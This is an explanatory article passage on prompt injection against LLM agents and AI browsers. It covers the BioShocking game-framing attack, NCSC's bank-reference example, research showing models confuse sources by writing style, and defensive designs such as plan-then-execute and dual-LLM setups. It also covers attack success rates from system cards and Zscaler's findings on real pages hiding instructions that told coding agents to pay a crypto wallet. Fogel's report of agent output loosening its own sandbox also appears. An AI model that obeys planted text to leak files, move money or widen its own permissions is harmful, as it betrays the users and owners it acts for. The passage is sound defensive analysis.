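Six months later, the security firm LayerX reported an attack called BioShocking that worked on Atlas and other AI browsers (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The attack got the browser's AI to act as if it were playing a game whose rules replaced its usual restrictions. All six tools that LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the companies had not yet fixed the problem (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). OpenAI's training may have stopped many other attacks, but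 this fairly simple one still worked on a product that OpenAI had been hardening since before its launch.

OpenAI then withdrew Atlas after about ten months, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026 and that it was moving the browser agent into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The replacement can also log in to users' accounts, so it needs the same protection.

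## Why was there no clean fix, and is there one now?

Confirmation requests and address checks limit the damage after planted text has taken control of a chatbot. On 30 August 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the takeover itself might never be preventable. David C, its technical director for platforms research, whose surname the NCSC withholds, wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs* that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue with LLM technology". He cited research suggesting that an LLM cannot inherently tell an instruction from the data supplied to help carry it out, a problem Greshake and colleagues had described that February.

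His example is a bank that gives its customers an LLM assistant that can answer questions about their accounts and carry out instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction request and hides a prompt injection in the reference, a short note that would normally say something like "rent". Later the customer asks the assistant whether they are spending more this month. The assistant has to read the recent transactions to answer, so the attacker's note becomes part of the LLM's prompt. If the LLM follows the instructions in it, the assistant sends the customer's money to the attacker.

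The customer has done nothing careless, and the bank's payment system receives a valid request from the customer's own assistant. The bank can't just hide references from the LLM, because customers will want to ask about them. The avoidable mistake was letting the assistant move money while it was answering a question about spending.

David C advised organisations to design their systems so that they could accept the worst outcome of anything the LLM was permitted to do. He compared LLMs to beta software, which a sensible company might not allow to make transactions for customers. The bank example was hypothetical, but he noted that developers of early LLM products had already seen attempted injections.

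In a second NCSC post from the same day, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, Martin R similarly wrote that there were no failsafe measures against prompt injection, but that a developer could put a system of fixed rules around the model to block damaging actions even when it was prompted to take them. The bank, for instance, could have its ordinary app require the customer's approval for any payment to a new recipient.

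### Why the database remedy doesn't carry over

Security specialists had seen a similar problem in SQL injection, which has troubled websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for storing and looking up records in a database. Suppose a website lets visitors search for a surname, and a careless programmer builds the command by pasting whatever the visitor types into the middle of a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a surname can end the search early and add their own command, perhaps one that lists every customer.

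The remedy is a parameterised query. The programmer gives the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and supplies the text separately. The command is already fixed, so the database only compares the text with surnames, even if the text is valid SQL.

In 2023 David C described SQL injection as an attack that the industry understood and now saw much less often. By December 2025 he thought the comparison was dangerous, because it led experienced web developers to expect an equivalent fix for prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* he argued that there may never be one. An LLM receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. No part of that sequence is reserved for text that the LLM can't treat as a command.

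Developers can train an LLM to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction, or put markers around outside text. David C expected these methods to make attacks harder, and he recommended some of them. But in his view they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He was particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He also told readers to beware of any product that is sold as able to "stop" prompt injection.

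He suggested thinking of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, such as the compiler that overwrote Tymshare's billing records, but he argued that they can only reduce the risk from an LLM. They should therefore assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the LLM can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software. They should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries before an injection works. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a bad use for an LLM.

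The history of SQL injection is also a reason to hurry. According to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on databases but few had protected themselves. It took a decade of leaks to produce safer defaults. He feared a similar wave of breaches if companies build LLMs into most of their applications before thinking about injection.

His argument from next-token prediction is suggestive but not conclusive. An LLM has no built-in distinction between French and English either, but it learns to tell them apart very well. In principle, it could also learn through training to treat retrieved text purely as information. So a lot depends on whether current models have learned this, and which cues they use.

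### Tags and writing style

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested this by looking inside the models. Chat software marks the source of each part of a prompt with tags, like the labels in GPT-4's chat format. Companies train their models to obey the user's text and to use a tool's output only as information. An attacker who plants text in a web page controls the wording but not the tag, so the tag ought to be a good defence. (Greshake and colleagues' GPT-4 tests had not tried this defence, because the planted text carried the developer's label.)

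The team first needed a way to measure which source a model associates with a piece of text. They placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of five tags, then trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags.

They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If the tags determined how a model represents text, the classifier should have identified nearly all of these messages as tool output. But in the four models they examined, the style of the writing had more influence than the tag. The classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

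To connect this with attacks, the researchers wrote 212 templates that presented the same command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in different ways. Some templates included a false statement about who had written the command. The researchers put the completed templates into web pages and had an agent (an LLM that can take actions with tools) summarise the pages. They sampled 1,000 attempts, scored each by how strongly the model's internal activity marked the command as the user's, and grouped them by score. The agent leaked the file in 2% of attempts in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest. The researchers could compute the score before the model began its answer.

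This is fairly strong evidence that confusion about sources contributes to successful injections, but weaker evidence that it explains nearly all of them, because wording that raises the score might also work for other reasons. The team partly addressed this by checking the templates that claimed to quote the user, and found that higher scores went with more leaks within that group too. The internal measurements also cover only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

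Ye and colleagues also explain why models can do well on tests of prompt injection and then fail against determined attackers. A model might ignore a planted command because it came from a web page, or because it resembles attacks from the model's training. Resistance of the second kind often wouldn't work against new attacks, while the first kind would. In one of their experiments, ordinary planted commands worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model, while a new type of attack the team devised worked 56% to 70% of the time on every model. They conclude that current defences rely mainly on recognising known attacks. If so, OpenAI will have to keep training its browser agent against newly discovered attacks indefinitely.

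Ye and colleagues' diagnosis is slightly more hopeful than David C's. If the flaw lies in what models have learned about sources, different training or a different model design might fix it. They list this as an open question.

### Restricting the agent

A more practical reply to the pessimists is to accept that an LLM will sometimes obey planted text, and to build the surrounding software so that doing so causes little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

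The simplest design lets the LLM choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A customer service chatbot built this way could do little more than send customers a link to their last order or point them to the password settings. Text planted in the order can't influence the LLM, because the LLM never reads the order.

A less restrictive design, plan-then-execute, has the LLM list its actions before it reads any outside content. Ordinary software then allows only those actions. In the NCSC's bank example, the customer asks about this month's spending, and the LLM plans to read the transactions, compare the totals and answer. If the attacker's note contains an instruction to transfer money, the software blocks the transfer because it isn't in the plan. The same design would have stopped the email theft through ChatGPT's plugins, because the victim had asked only for a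 web page and the call to Gmail came from planted text.

The note could still make the assistant give a false answer about the customer's spending. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a user who tells an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can change the email's contents.

Willison's dual LLM design from 2023 further divides the work between two models. A privileged LLM plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined LLM that has no tools. If the task is to find an email address in a document and write to it, the quarantined LLM finds the address and ordinary software stores it under a placeholder name. The privileged LLM then requests an email to the placeholder, and the software fills in the real address when it sends the message.

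Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took this idea to its limit in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, the LLM writes a small program for each task. The program calls the tools and passes untrusted text to LLMs that have no tools. David C called the paper one of the first major publications on preventing harm from prompt injection through design.

Like OpenAI's address check, these designs don't depend on how persuasive the planted text is, and they are a real advance on 2023. But they prevent the agent from doing arbitrary tasks. A plan written in advance can't cover a request to read the morning's email and deal with whatever comes up, because the right actions depend on what is in the emails. Such open-ended requests are a large part of an agent's appeal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation, and think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be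 able to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models.

David C liked a simpler rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An LLM reading email from strangers would have no access to tools that a stranger shouldn't use. The rule is easy to remember and clearly right for the transfer in the bank example. But taken literally, it would also break the assistant, which would lose access to the customer's spending when it read a stranger's payment request, because the stranger has no right to see that spending.

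Taking away tools also doesn't stop an attacker who only wants a false answer. In another of David C's examples, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's LLM approve it for interview. Having a separate LLM assess each CV would stop applicants from lowering each other's scores, but not from raising their own.

Restrictions can also fail in practice. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to the software security organisation OWASP. Fogel described some attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands had helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed. In others, the agent's own output had changed the limits of the sandbox that was supposed to contain it.

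Fogel also discussed Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Under Meta's Rule of Two, developers should allow an agent at most two of these in a session unless a human approves its actions. Fogel thought the rule helped reduce damage but was not a complete defence, since researchers had already shown attacks that needed only two. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that human approval is also unreliable, because tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions.

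### How often attacks succeed

General-purpose agents still depend heavily on the LLM ignoring planted text. Companies have made progress on this, and some now publish figures on it in system cards, which describe a new model's tests.

Google DeepMind (2025) generated indirect injections automatically and trained its Gemini models to ignore them, and reported that this did not significantly affect performance on normal tasks. SecurityWeek reported results for an attack that repeatedly tests candidate texts, discards the failures and refines the rest. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. This is a substantial improvement, but the attack still works often enough to be useful to an attacker.

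The success of an attack depends heavily on the setting, as Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. According to VentureBeat, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen and was given more time to reason, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%, and safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%.

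These figures suggest that some attacks are much harder to resist than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, about 86% of attackers would succeed within ten tries. The actual rate was lower than that even after 200 tries, so some attacks presumably worked quickly while others kept failing. Many agents may visit a planted web page, so the success rate over many attempts matters more there than the rate for one.

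In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the outside company Gray Swan. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly under a reassuring headline.

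Both accounts could be right, because a model can do best on one benchmark and worse on others. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between two earlier models on its coding and computer-use safety tests. Simula noted similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so newer models don't reliably improve on every measure. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a November review of a later system card, still included prompt injection in agents in its contents list.

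TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few direct injections through chat succeeded in OpenAI's tests, but the rate was higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. This is roughly what one would expect from the problem the NCSC described, because a company can make a model more cautious about what users type, but an agent has to read outside content closely to be useful.

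### Attacks on real websites

Researchers and hobbyists produced the well-known demonstrations in 2023. By 2026 criminals were planting instructions in web pages too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented on real websites. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. They hid the instructions by moving text off the visible part of the page or placing it in metadata, which software reads but visitors don't see.

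One site imitated the documentation for a Python code library. It told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, then explained how to pay the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. It also tried to cheat human programmers. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden instructions to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site and rank it first.

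Zscaler then tested its own agent on the sites in a sandbox, using 26 different LLMs. Four, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly judged the imitation DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but no model was fooled when it had the genuine site to compare.

The attempts were real, and the tests showed they could work on some models. Mascellino reported no case of either site taking money from someone's agent outside the sandbox. This isn't very strong evidence that nobody lost money, since the owner of a coding agent might easily overlook a $3 payment.
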